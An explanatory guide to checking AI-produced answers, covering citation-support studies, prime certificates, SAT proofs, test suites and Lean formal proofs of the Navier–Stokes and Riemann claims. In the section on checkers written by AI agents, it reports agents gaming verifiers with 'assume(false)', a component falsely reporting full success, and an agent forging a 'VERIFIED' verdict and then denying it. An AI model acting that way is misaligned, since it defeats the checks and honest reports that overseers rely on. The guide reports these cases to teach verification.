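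The checker first finds the guideline on the issuing association's website and searches for the quoted words, which are genuine. The dose, the purpose and the advice to counsel the patient all match the claim, but the quotation doesn't mention the twelfth week. It also starts mid-sentence, after the words that would identify which women the recommendation covers. The checker has to read the whole recommendation to see whether it applies to this woman, and look nearby for the starting week. If the guideline doesn't give one, that part of the claim needs another source.

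The guidelines in the test came from the American Heart Association and the American Diabetes Association. Both are suitable authorities, but one of the four guidelines dates from 2019, so the checker should note the edition and look for a newer one. Another guideline of equal standing could also give contrary advice. If the woman has diabetes, for example, the checker should see what the diabetes association recommends. If it recommends a different dose, the quoted passage can't settle the question.

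### How errors add up

The more cited claims an answer contains, the more likely it is that at least one is unsupported. Suppose an answer contains ten cited claims, each with a 0.95 probability that its source supports it, and the errors are independent. The probability that all ten are supported is 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60, so about four such answers in ten contain at least one unsupported claim. For 95 per cent of answers to be fully supported, each claim would need a probability of about 0.995. If one of the ten claims is unsupported, a reader who checks three at random has only a 30 per cent chance of finding it.

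Real errors tend to occur together in the same answer. SourceCheckup, the project behind the defibrillator example, put 1,200 medical questions to five models and compared each statement with the cited sources. Stanford HAI reports that about 30 per cent of the statements by GPT-4 with web search were unsupported, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one. If the errors had been independent, only about a third of answers with three statements would have been fully supported (0.7³ ≈ 0.34), and fewer of the longer ones. In fact, more than half of all its answers were fully supported, which suggests that some answers had several errors and others had none, so finding one unsupported claim is a good reason to check the rest.

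Those models are now old, and the results came from a preprint. The final article appeared in *Nature Communications* in 2025. According to Zhang and colleagues, it found that at least half of the models' responses were not fully supported.

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC had journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assess more than 3,000 answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) reports at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers, serious sourcing problems in 31 per cent, and major inaccuracies in 20 per cent. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports significant sourcing problems in 72 per cent of Gemini's answers but in under 25 per cent for each of the others. The broadcasters compete with AI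 assistants for audiences, so they had an interest in the result.

Research agents are much better at finding relevant pages than at reporting them correctly. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) used 130 research questions to test agents built on fourteen models. For the eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94 per cent of links worked and at least 80 per cent of cited pages were on the right subject. But the pages supported the facts attributed to them in only 39 to 77 per cent of cases. A working link to a page on the right topic is therefore little evidence for the claim.

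When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of facts with support fell from 79 to 17 per cent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. They suggest that the models mix up facts when combining too many sources. Their method may exaggerate the failures, because it treated each citation as covering all the uncited sentences before it in a passage and counted a claim as a failure if the automated judge was uncertain about it.

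A more recent test of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, also found weak support. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used an automated checker on 12,175 cited statements from medical summaries. The checker classified 47.1 per cent as supported by the cited pages. Another 4,996 factual statements in the same summaries had no citation.

A bad citation doesn't always mean that the system invented the claim. In many research agents, one component searches, another takes notes, and a third writes the report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compared each component's sentences with the material it had received. In Nvidia's AI-Q, 84.7 per cent of the errors in the final reports arose in the report-writing component. About 31 per cent of that component's errors were statements that its material didn't support. The rest were citation mistakes,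 such as leaving out a source that the sentence needed. A reader who finds a bad citation can therefore check the answer's other sources before rejecting the claim.

### Did the system use the source?

A citation can support an answer that the model didn't get from the cited document. For example, a model may have learned during training that Kampala is the capital of Uganda, answer from memory, and cite a document that happens to confirm it. A reader can use that citation to verify the answer, but it isn't a faithful account of where the model got it.

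van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for this inside Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model. They asked it each question twice, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied some of the network's intermediate values from one run into the other, and measured how this changed its tendency to add a citation. The decision depended heavily on whether the name in the question, such as Uganda, also appeared in the document. The values at the point where the model gave its answer were not among the strongest influences, as one would expect if it cited the document because it had used it.

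Van Dort and Heuss also amplified the parts of the network that promote citing, which restored over 90 per cent of missing citations with almost no effect on whether the answers were correct. Citing and answering can evidently be partly separate, at least in a small model with one-sentence documents. The experiment doesn't measure how often larger systems cite sources they didn't use.

If a checker has read the cited source and completed the other checks, it hardly matters whether the system consulted that source or answered from memory, because the evidence for the claim is the same either way. The difference matters to someone who hasn't read the source and takes the citation as a sign that the system consulted it. It also matters when documents change. If a hospital lowers a recommended dose in its guideline but the system answers from memory, it may give the old dose and cite the new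 guideline.

### Automated support checkers

Software can do some of this checking. Most support checkers are language models that compare a claim with the cited text and label the support as full, partial or absent. The one in *MedCite* (2025) receives only the document and the statement. *An Evidence-Grounded Research Assistant for Functional Genomics and Drug Target Assessment* adds a rule-based program that flags any gene or pathway identifier in the answer that is missing from the evidence. A statement must pass both checks, so the system accepts fewer bad claims but rejects more good ones.

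These checkers can agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. Zhang and colleagues had two members of their team label 70 cases without seeing the model's verdicts. On Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the model's agreement was 0.86 with one person and 0.81 with the other, and the two people's agreement with each other was 0.85. Hirsch and colleagues gave their checker a harder task, which included identifying the type of error, and it matched the human verdict on 76 per cent of 50 sentences.

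Suppose a checker correctly judges 90 per cent of supported claims and 90 per cent of unsupported ones. Given 1,000 claims, of which 50 are unsupported, it passes 855 supported claims and 5 unsupported ones. The unsupported share is therefore about 0.6 per cent of the claims that pass, down from 5 per cent of the original set. But the checker also flags 95 supported claims along with 45 unsupported ones, and a person has to tell them apart.

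None of this tests whether the source is right. If a guideline misprints a dose of 5 mg as 50 mg and the system copies it, even a checker that judges support perfectly will find 50 mg in the guideline and pass the claim. Asking a second AI system may not help, because it may find the same guideline or a page that copied it. *When fluency outpaces provenance* (Peng and Feng, 2026) advises people to examine the sources behind agreeing answers before treating the agreement as confirmation. To catch the misprint, the checker needs a source that doesn't depend on the guideline, such as the report of the trial that tested the dose.

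## Checking an answer that was computed

When an AI system calculates an answer, it can provide what a checker needs to reproduce it, usually a program and its output. The checker must then confirm that the program answers the question asked, the code is correct, and the output came from running it on the stated input.

Suppose a program decides whether a number *n* is prime by raising 2 to the power *n* − 1, dividing by *n*, and printing "prime" if the remainder is 1. Every prime above 2 passes, so the program correctly prints "prime" for 8191. But it also prints "prime" for 2047, which is 23 × 89. The code has no bug, but it tests for a remainder of 1 rather than for what the user wants to know, whether *n* is prime, and a few numbers that aren't prime also leave that remainder.

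A programmer can also choose a method that works but write a loop that ends one step early. Even a correct program doesn't help if someone typed 8911 instead of 8191, or if a language model wrote the program and invented the output. Running the program again on the number in the question exposes a wrong input or an invented output, but not a bug or a bad method.

### A program's trace for 8191

The Lucas–Lehmer test is a better method for numbers that are one less than a power of 2, such as 8191 = 2¹³ − 1. It starts from 4. Each step squares the current number, subtracts 2, and keeps the remainder after division by 8191. For 2¹³ − 1 the test takes 11 steps, and the number is prime exactly when the last remainder is 0. A program that carries out the test can print every value along the way:

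4, 14, 194, 4870, 3953, 5970, 1857, 36, 1294, 3470, 128, 0

A record like this of a program's intermediate values is called a *trace*. It lets the checker test each step with a pocket calculator, without reading the code. For example, 194² − 2 = 37,634, and subtracting 4 × 8191 leaves 4870. At the last step, 128² − 2 = 16,382, which is 2 × 8191. If the program's loop had ended one step early, it would have stopped at 128 and reported that 8191 isn't prime. A reader who counted the steps would have seen why.

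A final 0 proves the claim for a reason that takes a little algebra. Let *x* = 2 + √3. Then 1/*x* = 2 − √3, and *x* + 1/*x* = 4, the starting value. Squaring *x* + 1/*x* and subtracting 2 gives *x*² + 1/*x*², so each step doubles the power, and after 11 steps the value is *x*²⁰⁴⁸ + 1/*x*²⁰⁴⁸. If that is 0 once multiples of 8191 are ignored, then *x*⁴⁰⁹⁶ = −1 and *x*⁸¹⁹² = 1. The powers of *x* therefore take 8192 different values before they repeat. (If the cycle were shorter, its length would divide 4096, and *x*⁴⁰⁹⁶ would be 1.)

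Suppose 8191 were not prime. It would have a prime factor no larger than 89, because the next prime is 97 and 97² is more than 8191. The same argument works if we ignore multiples of that factor instead, so the powers of *x* would still take 8192 different values. But each value has the form *a* + *b*√3, with at most 89 choices each for *a* and *b*, so there are at most 7921 values. So 8191 has no such factor and is prime.

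A checker who accepts the trace relies on this theorem and their own arithmetic, so they don't need to trust the program or the system that wrote it.

### A certificate for 8191

The certificate for a prime works for numbers of any form. For 8191, it consists of the number 17 and the factors of 8190, which is 2 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 13. The checker first confirms that 17⁸¹⁹⁰ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 8191. Then, for each prime factor *q* of 8190, it confirms that 17 to the power 8190/*q* leaves a remainder other than 1.

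| *q* | 8190/*q* | Remainder of 17 to that power |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4095 | 8190 |
| 3 | 2730 | 8100 |
| 5 | 1638 | 3002 |
| 7 | 1170 | 3085 |
| 13 | 630 | 8 |

Computing these powers takes less work than it appears to. Squaring 17 repeatedly and keeping the remainder each time gives 289 for 17², 1611 for 17⁴, 6965 for 17⁸, and so on. Since 630 = 512 + 64 + 32 + 16 + 4 + 2, the checker gets 17⁶³⁰ by multiplying the six corresponding results and keeping the remainder.

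Because 17⁸¹⁹⁰ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 8191, the remainders of the powers of 17 repeat after 8190 steps or after some smaller number that divides 8190. Any such smaller number would also divide one of the five exponents in the table, and that row would show a remainder of 1. No row does, so the powers of 17 leave 8190 different remainders. Only 8190 remainders other than 0 exist, so every number from 1 to 8190 is among them. Each of these numbers can be multiplied by some power of 17 to leave a remainder of 1, so none shares a factor greater than 1 with 8191. Any factor of 8191 between 1 and 8191 would be one of these numbers, so 8191 has no such factor and is prime.

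The factors in the certificate must themselves be prime, which a careless checker might not check. For example, a certificate for 85, which is 5 × 17, could offer the number 4 and the "prime factors" 84 = 6 × 14. When divided by 85, 4⁸⁴ leaves a remainder of 1, and both 4¹⁴ and 4⁶ leave 16, so all the calculations give the required results even though 85 is not prime. Vaughan Pratt, who devised these certificates in 1975, prevented this by giving each large factor its own certificate, and so on down to primes that anyone recognises.

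For 8191, dividing by the 24 primes up to 89 is quicker than either method. Such division becomes impractical for a number with a hundred digits, while the certificate stays short. Producing the certificate can be very hard because it requires factoring *n* − 1, but the system does that work, not the checker.

### Programs that certify their answers

A program that returns a certificate with every answer is a *certifying algorithm*. One of the oldest examples finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Suppose a builder wants the largest square tile that exactly covers a floor measuring 1071 by 462 centimetres. The program returns 21, along with the numbers 7 and −3 as the certificate. The checker confirms that 21 divides both lengths and that 7 × 462 − 3 × 1071 = 21. The side of any other tile that fits must also divide both lengths, so it must divide 21 and can't be larger.

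This example meets the conditions that Kurt Mehlhorn, who co-wrote *Certifying Algorithms*, gives in his slides on the theory of these programs. A wrong answer must have no valid certificate, the proof of this must be elementary, and the certificate must be trivial to check. A wrong answer can then pass only if the program and the checker both have bugs that happen to hide each other.

According to Mehlhorn, every deterministic program has a certifying version in principle. A full record of the run, together with a proof that the program is correct, can always serve as the certificate. But checking that record takes about as long as running the program again, so the challenge is to find a shorter certificate. Programs that accept a small chance of error to save time have no certifying version, because no valid certificate can exist for their wrong answers.

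### Proving that nothing works

Many practical problems require finding out whether any set of yes-or-no choices can meet a list of conditions. Engineers checking chip designs give such lists to programs called *SAT solvers* (short for "satisfiability"). If the solver finds choices that work, it prints them, and the checker tests them against each condition. If it reports that none exist, the checker has no choices to test, even though this is often the answer that matters. It can mean, for example, that no attack on a system is possible.

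In the two-table seating problem, an odd ring of quarrelling guests proved that the guests couldn't be seated. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (Cruz-Filipe, Marques-Silva and Schneider-Kamp, 2016) explains why a SAT solver can't count on such a short proof. Most computer scientists believe that no kind of certificate stays short for every impossible list of conditions. Solvers instead write out a trace of their reasoning, which can be enormous.

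A small example shows what such a trace contains. A host has four conditions: (1) Ann or Ben comes; (2) Ann comes or Ben stays away; (3) Ben comes or Ann stays away; (4) at least one of them stays away. The solver adds line 5, "Ann comes", with the note "1, 2". If Ann stayed away, Ben would have to come under condition 1, which would violate condition 2. The solver then adds line 6, "contradiction", with the note "5, 3, 4". Since Ann comes, Ben must also come under condition 3, which violates condition 4. The notes list which lines to use and in what order, so the checker never has to search.

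In *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) applied this method to the question of whether the whole numbers can be split into two groups so that neither contains three numbers with *a*² + *b*² = *c*², such as 3, 4 and 5. The mathematician Ronald Graham had offered 100 dollars for an answer. The solver found a split of the numbers up to 7824, which a computer can check in a second. No split exists for the numbers up to 7825, and the proof fills almost 200 terabytes.

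To produce the proof, Heule and colleagues divided the problem into a million cases and had a solver refute each one. A further proof shows that the cases cover every possibility. The work took about 35,000 processor hours. The proof was too big to share, so they published a 68-gigabyte file from which anyone can regenerate it in about 13,000 processor hours and check it in another 16,000. Checking the answer therefore takes nearly as much processor time as finding it did. But anyone who checks the proof doesn't have to trust the solver, which is a complicated program full of shortcuts. They only have to trust the checking program and the 19 lines of code that turned the question into conditions.

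Heule and colleagues describe proofs of this kind as, to a human reader, "a giant heap of random information". Their paper also gives a reason a person can follow. In every valid split of the numbers up to 7824, 5180 and 5865 are in one group and 625 and 7800 are in the other. Since 5180² + 5865² and 625² + 7800² both equal 7825², the number 7825 fits in neither group. A reader can confirm both sums in a minute and feel that the matter is settled, but the sums don't support the claim about every valid split, which rests on the solver's search.

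Cruz-Filipe and colleagues addressed the remaining need to trust the checking program. They designed a format in which, as in the example of Ann and Ben, each step lists the earlier lines it needs in the right order. A checker for this format fits in 25 lines of Python. On 280 problems from solver competitions, a fast version took 14 minutes, while the standard checker, drat-trim, took more than a day. However, a modified drat-trim had already done the hard work of putting the steps in order for the fast version. They then built a version with a machine-checked proof of its own correctness and ran it on the 200-terabyte proof, which passed.

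A prose summary can't replace such a file. In *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates*, Rodriguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026) trained a small network to turn certificates about financial compliance into ordinary sentences. A second network tried to rebuild each certificate from the sentences alone, and a program compared the result with the original. By this measure, 90.0 per cent of 420 explanations contained nothing that wasn't in the certificate. That makes them useful to an auditor who wants to know what a certificate claims. But the text may leave out steps for clarity, so anyone who wants to check the claim needs the certificate.

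### Checkers that AI agents wrote

Tobias Philipp, of the German company secunet Security Networks, had AI agents build checkers for several kinds of solver. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) reports that the agents, mostly Claude Opus 5.5, wrote all the code and proofs. A person decided what to build and reviewed the specifications, which state exactly what a checker may accept, but nobody read the code. Most certificate formats have two checkers, which separate agents wrote with different tools. Each checker comes with a machine-checked proof that it accepts only true claims.

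The checkers accepted certificates for all 3,726 solver answers that a code-verification tool needed to verify 20 software packages. Three of those packages were the new checkers. The other 17 were small examples from the same project, so the result doesn't show how well the method would work on other people's code.

The more striking results are the faults the work exposed in established tools. Drat-trim treats a number with a leading zero as octal (base 8), so it reads −010 as −8. As a result, it accepts a one-line "proof" that a set of conditions is impossible to meet when it can be met. The solver z3, which many verification tools rely on, wrongly reported that no set drawn from the numbers 0 to 3 can contain 0 and also have four members when combined with itself. The set of all four numbers does both.

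Another solver, Sundance, produced a valid proof for the wrong problem. Its input can contain temporary assumptions and commands to drop them later. Sundance ignored those commands, found a contradiction that involved an assumption it should have dropped, and certified that the whole problem was impossible. One of Philipp's verified checkers correctly accepted the proof, because the problem Sundance had solved was impossible. To catch the error, a checker must itself read the original question and confirm that the certificate refers to it.

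The agents' reports on their own work were also unreliable. Philipp cites an earlier project in which a model learned to pass its verifier by writing "assume(false)", an instruction to take a falsehood as given, which makes any claim provable. In the new project, one component reported full success in every round while independent reviewers, also AI agents, kept finding ways to get false claims past it. Philipp then planted defects. The verified checkers rejected every false certificate, but the ordinary software around them let defects through in six places. An agent instructed to attack the system changed the function that prints the verdict so that it could print "VERIFIED" for a rejected proof, then stated in its final report that it had created nothing.

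Philipp fixed these gaps, but the fixes run under the same user account as the agents, so an agent that tried to disable them might succeed. All the agents also came from one family of models, so a reviewer may miss the same kinds of errors as the agent whose work it reviews. The specifications matter most, because even a checker that has been proved correct will pass wrong answers if its specification allows them.

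### Proofs that a program ran

Sometimes the checker can't run the program again, because it takes too long or uses private data. Cryptographers have built systems that attach a short proof of execution to a program's output. The checker can use the proof to confirm that a particular program, run on a particular input, produced that output. Checking the proof takes far less work than running the program.

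In the Lucas–Lehmer trace, for example, each line must follow from the one before by a fixed equation, such as 194² − 2 = 4 × 8191 + 4870. If a trace had a million lines, testing a few at random would almost certainly miss a single false one. The cryptographic method encodes the whole trace as polynomials. Two different polynomials can agree at only a limited number of points, so one false line makes the equations fail almost everywhere, and a few random tests will very probably expose it. Whoever makes the proof must commit to the trace before learning which points will be tested.

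*Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) proposes using this machinery for rules as well as programs. For example, before an AI agent pays an invoice, it would have to prove that the payment meets the company's policy. A compiler would first turn each condition in the policy into an arithmetic expression that equals 0 if the condition holds and is positive if it doesn't. "These two amounts are equal" becomes the square of their difference, "and" becomes addition, and "or" becomes multiplication.

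For example, the policy might require the invoice to match the order and either employee 1 or employee 2 to approve it. For an invoice of 480 euros against an order of 480 euros, approved by employee 2, the sum is (480 − 480)² + (2 − 1)² × (2 − 2)² = 0, so the payment complies. If employee 3 had approved it instead, the sum would be 0 + 2² × 1² = 4, and the system would refuse the payment. The agent could prove that the result is 0 without revealing the invoice. Gabbay gives the mathematics but not yet a working system.

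A proof of this sort covers only the formal rule. As Gabbay says, it doesn't show that the policy was wise or that the compiler translated it correctly. In the example, the agent can prove that the invoice matches the order even if the goods never arrived, because the policy doesn't mention delivery.

The same limit applies to proofs that a program ran. The Great Internet Mersenne Prime Search, a volunteer project, uses certificates designed for one long calculation. In 2024, such a certificate confirmed that a volunteer's computer had correctly run a test on 2¹³⁶²⁷⁹⁸⁴¹ − 1, a number with more than 41 million digits. But the test was the same kind that wrongly passes 2047, so even a perfect certificate could not establish that the number was prime. The project established that with the Lucas–Lehmer test. Likewise, a proof that a particular neural network produced an answer would show that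 nobody had swapped the network for one that needs less computation, but not that the answer was correct.

### What passing the tests is worth

Most software that AI systems write comes with no certificate. The usual evidence that it works is that it passes its tests. Each test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Tests are a weaker check than a certificate because they cover only the chosen inputs. The faulty prime program from the start of this section gives the right answer for every number from 3 to 340 and first fails at 341, which is 11 × 31. It is wrong about only 22 numbers below 10,000, so a hundred random tests in that range would expose the fault about one time in five.

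The tests can also be wrong. SWE-Bench Pro is a set of programming tasks taken from the history of real software projects. A model receives a description of a change and writes the code, which must pass tests the model can't see. In February 2026, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement for an older set in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. In July, after an audit, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* and estimated that about 30 per cent of the 731 public tasks are broken.

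An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then examined each one in its original software environment, and a researcher made the final judgment, finding 200 broken (27.4 per cent of the whole set). Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and by their judgments 249 were broken (34.1 per cent). Neither review covered the 445 tasks the filter hadn't flagged, so the true share could be higher. OpenAI has an interest in finding broken tasks, since its own models take this test and broken tasks can excuse their failures. But *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a separate audit of the whole set, found 15 to 24 per cent of the tasks unsolvable, some because the tests required the exact class names that the original programmers had used.

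Some of the faulty tests that OpenAI found require details missing from the description, so they reject correct programs. In the terms used for certificates, these tests are incomplete. Other tests are unsound, because they cover too little of the requested change and pass programs that are only half finished. The agents' review found this second fault in 4.1 per cent of all tasks (about 30), and the engineers found it in 9.4 per cent (about 69). Misleading descriptions can also make a pass unreliable, because a program may then satisfy the tests without doing what the description requested. Because some of the faults cause tests to reject correct programs, the audit does not imply that 30 per cent of passing programs are wrong.

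The best models pass 80.3 per cent of the tasks, so if 30 per cent are broken, these models must pass at least a third of the broken ones. They could pass a broken task because its test is too easy, because they guess a hidden requirement, or because they have seen the original solution. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

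A checker who has only tests can at least measure how well they catch errors by deliberately adding errors to the program and rerunning the tests. Philipp describes a reviewer who did this to one of the agents' components. Of 18 altered versions, 15 passed all of the agents' tests, including one that confused "greater than" with "greater than or equal to". It took 101 new tests to catch them all.

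## Checking an answer that comes with a formal proof

A proof covers every case, whereas a test runs a program on only one input. Readers usually check a proof by following the argument, but a program can check each step of a proof written in a formal language. AI systems now write formal proofs that are millions of lines long. Nobody can read these in full, but someone still has to work out what they prove.

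### How a proof assistant works

A *proof assistant* is software for writing and checking formal proofs. Most AI systems that do mathematics use one called Lean. Suppose someone wants to prove in Lean that the square of an odd number is always odd. They first define a number *n* as odd if some whole number *k* satisfies *n* = 2*k* + 1. The proof must then show that *n*² has the same form by supplying a whole number to use in place of *k*. The number 2*k*² + 2*k* works, because (2*k* + 1)² = 2(2*k*² + 2*k*) + 1. For example, if *n* is 7, then *k* is 3, 2*k*² + 2*k* is 24, and 7² = 2 × 24 + 1 = 49.

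The author can find that number in any way, including by guessing. Lean expands the proof into elementary steps, each of which applies a fixed logical rule or unfolds a definition. A small program called the *kernel* then accepts or rejects each step. If the author had written 2*k*² + *k* by mistake, the two sides of the equation wouldn't match and the kernel would reject the proof.

So nobody needs to trust the prover, just as nobody needs to trust a SAT solver that supplies a certificate. Most of Lean is outside the kernel, including tools that fill in routine steps automatically. A bug in one of those tools can make a proof fail, but it can't make a correct kernel accept a false step. In the talk *Lean*, De Moura (2026), the system's chief architect, stresses that the kernel is small and that other programs can check the proofs Lean exports.

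Formal proofs used to be too much work for most research. Floris van Doorn, a mathematician in Bonn, said in Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI* (2025) that a one-page textbook proof could take days or weeks to formalise, even when the software already contained all the concepts. AI systems have removed much of that work. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) points out that several recent AI results came with a Lean proof from the start.

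### What to check, and in what order

The checker should start with the statement being proved, because a valid proof of the wrong statement doesn't verify the answer. A theorem's name doesn't guarantee what it states, so the checker has to read the statement itself, then look up the definition of each term and the definitions those depend on. The search usually ends at Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems that many mathematicians have examined. The checker should read most closely the definitions that the AI system wrote itself.

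The next step is to compile the files, which means having Lean process them from beginning to end. An error means a step failed. But files with no errors can still contain gaps, because Lean accepts the word "sorry" in place of a proof and only prints a warning. A problem list from the American Institute of Mathematics includes the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, as a one-line theorem whose entire proof is "sorry".

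An author can also declare the desired result as an *axiom*, a statement that Lean takes as given, and then "prove" the theorem by citing it. A Lean command lists every axiom that a theorem depends on and also shows any "sorry". An ordinary mathematical proof in Lean depends on at most three standard axioms, so the checker should investigate anything else on the list.

An earlier attempt on the Riemann hypothesis illustrates such gaps. In a discussion archived by the Lean community, the author concedes that his first version was more of a sketch than a finished formalisation. He writes that the rebuilt version has no extra axioms or placeholders, and that it presents the hypothesis as a proved lemma, where before there was only a definition. But he calls this lemma a biconditional, a statement of the form "A is true exactly when B is true". Such a lemma may be valid and still prove neither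 A nor B.

The checker should then export the proof and run it through an independently written kernel, because Lean's own kernel could have a bug. Lean files can also run code while they compile, so a hostile file might interfere with the check. The export lists only definitions and proof steps, so it has no code to run.

Finally, if the answer also comes with a proof in prose, the checker has to compare it with the formal proof. The kernel tests only the formal proof, and the prose may contain a different argument or a wrong one.

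### A valid proof about the wrong subtraction

*Statement match* requires the formal statement to express the question the user asked. It can fail when a symbol as simple as a minus sign has a different meaning in Lean. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so subtraction on them stops there, and 3 − 4 is 0. The kernel will therefore accept a proof that *n* − (*n* + 1) = 0 for every natural number *n*, although the result in ordinary subtraction is always −1. The proof compiles without gaps or unusual axioms, and every independent kernel will accept it too.

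Suppose a bank asks an AI system to prove that its software never lets an account go below zero. The system represents money as natural numbers and proves in Lean that the balance minus the withdrawal is always at least 0. This is true even for a withdrawal of 150 euros from an account that holds 100, because in Lean 100 − 150 is 0 for natural numbers. The software may still allow the overdraft. If the system had used integers, which include negative numbers, 100 − 150 would be −50 and the system could not have proved the claim.

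A checker can catch this mistake by putting a few small numbers into the statement and working out by hand what it means for them. Trying to derive something that should follow from the theorem also helps. A bank that tried to prove "no customer can withdraw more than they have" from the theorem above would fail, and the failure would point to the faulty definition.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about ninety years, mathematicians had asked whether the equations allow a smoothly moving fluid in three dimensions to "blow up", meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for a solution to each.

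OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, announced a proof that when a smooth outside force acts on a fluid at rest, the fluid's speed can become infinite while its total energy stays finite. In the solution, the fluid forms a vortex that narrows and stretches as it speeds up. About 10,000 AI agents running on an unreleased model found the proof in 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to produce and check a Lean version.

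The outside force matters when checking whether the proved statement matches the question. Under Clay's official description, a solver can win the prize by proving any one of four statements. Two are that smooth flows last forever, and the other two, which allow an outside force, are that they can break down. OpenAI says it proved both breakdown statements. That settles the prize problem as Clay wrote it, but not whether a fluid can blow up without an outside force. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, the claim in the published material is narrower than the one in the original announcement.

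Mathematicians believe the result mainly because of the Lean version. Scientific American wrote that certification in Lean all but guarantees the proof is correct, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) also attributed mathematicians' confidence to the Lean check. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that the code compiled as expected and that the community seemed to agree the proof was correct. NPR adds that a Lean proof counts as complete if it compiles. That standard is too loose, because a file also compiles when it uses Lean's placeholder "sorry" in place of missing proofs. The Clay institute was more careful, saying on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its review would be "deliberately unhurried".

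The same mathematicians say they have learned very little from the 166-page paper. James Maynard of Oxford told NPR that it had been very hard to extract any human understanding from it. Gómez-Serrano complains that it doesn't distinguish the important parts from the routine ones, or show how an idea in one place is used in another. He thinks it could advance the field after a serious rewrite. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University called the paper terribly written. He had been working on related equations and is in a dispute with OpenAI over whether it drew on his work.

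### Where the paper and the Lean proof differ

OpenAI's repository describes the Lean code as a formalisation of the results in the paper, but Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that the paper's argument has not passed Lean's kernel.

Their first example is the school-level claim that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof, which factorises the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². At *x* = 0 this product is −1, but the original expression is 1. When asked to write the argument in Lean, the chatbot used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and returned a proof that compiled. The valid Lean proof shows that the claim is true, but the user's own proof is still wrong.

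When an AI system translates a prose proof into Lean, the Lean argument can differ from the one in the prose. The system revises its code, with the prose as a guide, until the kernel accepts it, and no step checks that the two arguments match. If the prose contains an error, the system can succeed only by departing from the prose.

Bastounis and colleagues examined two steps in OpenAI's proof. The first, Lemma 8.6, limits how rapidly the solution of one equation can vary, given how rapidly the input varies. According to the paper, *m* + 4 derivatives of the input (its rate of change, the rate of change of that, and so on) are enough to control the solution and its first *m* derivatives. The closest theorem in the Lean code needs *m* + 5, so it is weaker than the paper's claim.

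The second step bounds the effect of pressure in an argument that two solutions must be the same. The paper's bound depends on one measure of the difference between their velocities. The Lean version's bound also depends on how steeply that difference changes from place to place and is proved differently, and neither formula can simply replace the other.

Neither discrepancy shows that the paper is wrong, and Bastounis and colleagues explicitly make no claim about whether it is. In the first case, the paper's short argument for *m* + 4 looks sound. It sums terms that shrink like 1/(1 + |*k*|)³ over a two-dimensional grid of points *k*, and that sum is finite. The Lean proof uses a fourth power, which requires an extra derivative. But because of the discrepancies, nobody can cite the Lean check as evidence for every lemma in the paper. A mathematician who wants to reuse Lemma 8.6 should check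 its prose proof or use the weaker version from the Lean code.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no general method can translate mathematical prose faithfully, because resolving its ambiguities is harder than the halting problem, the task of predicting whether any given program will ever stop. Their argument applies to methods that must work on every possible text, so a person can still compare one lemma with one theorem. The team did this with GPT-6 Astra's help, but they covered only two steps in a 166-page paper and describe the manual checking as delicate and very time-consuming.

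Their study does not change the answer to the Navier–Stokes problem. They accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct, but the paper's explanation of it remains unverified.

### Seventeen million lines

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a four-page note saying that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. He released a Lean library of about 17 million lines with it, but no paper.

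The Riemann hypothesis concerns the *zeta function*, which takes a complex number (a point on a plane) and returns another. The points where it returns 0 determine how far the prime numbers stray from their average spacing. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all these points, apart from those at −2, −4, −6 and so on, lie on a single vertical line. Computers have confirmed this for trillions of them, but there are infinitely many.

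Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* describes the method in the note. Alpöge started from a 1969 argument in which Sergei Stepanov proved a close relative of the hypothesis in an easier setting. Stepanov used a technique from calculus that fails for whole numbers. Alpöge says that he found a substitute, a chain of transformations, and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He admits that he isn't yet an expert in Claude's parts of the argument and that his account of them "might make zero sense".

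Without a paper, the reader has to rely on the Lean library, and the first thing to read is the statement being proved. Mathlib defines the Riemann hypothesis in one line, which means that if the zeta function is 0 at *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of *s* (its horizontal position on the plane) is ½.

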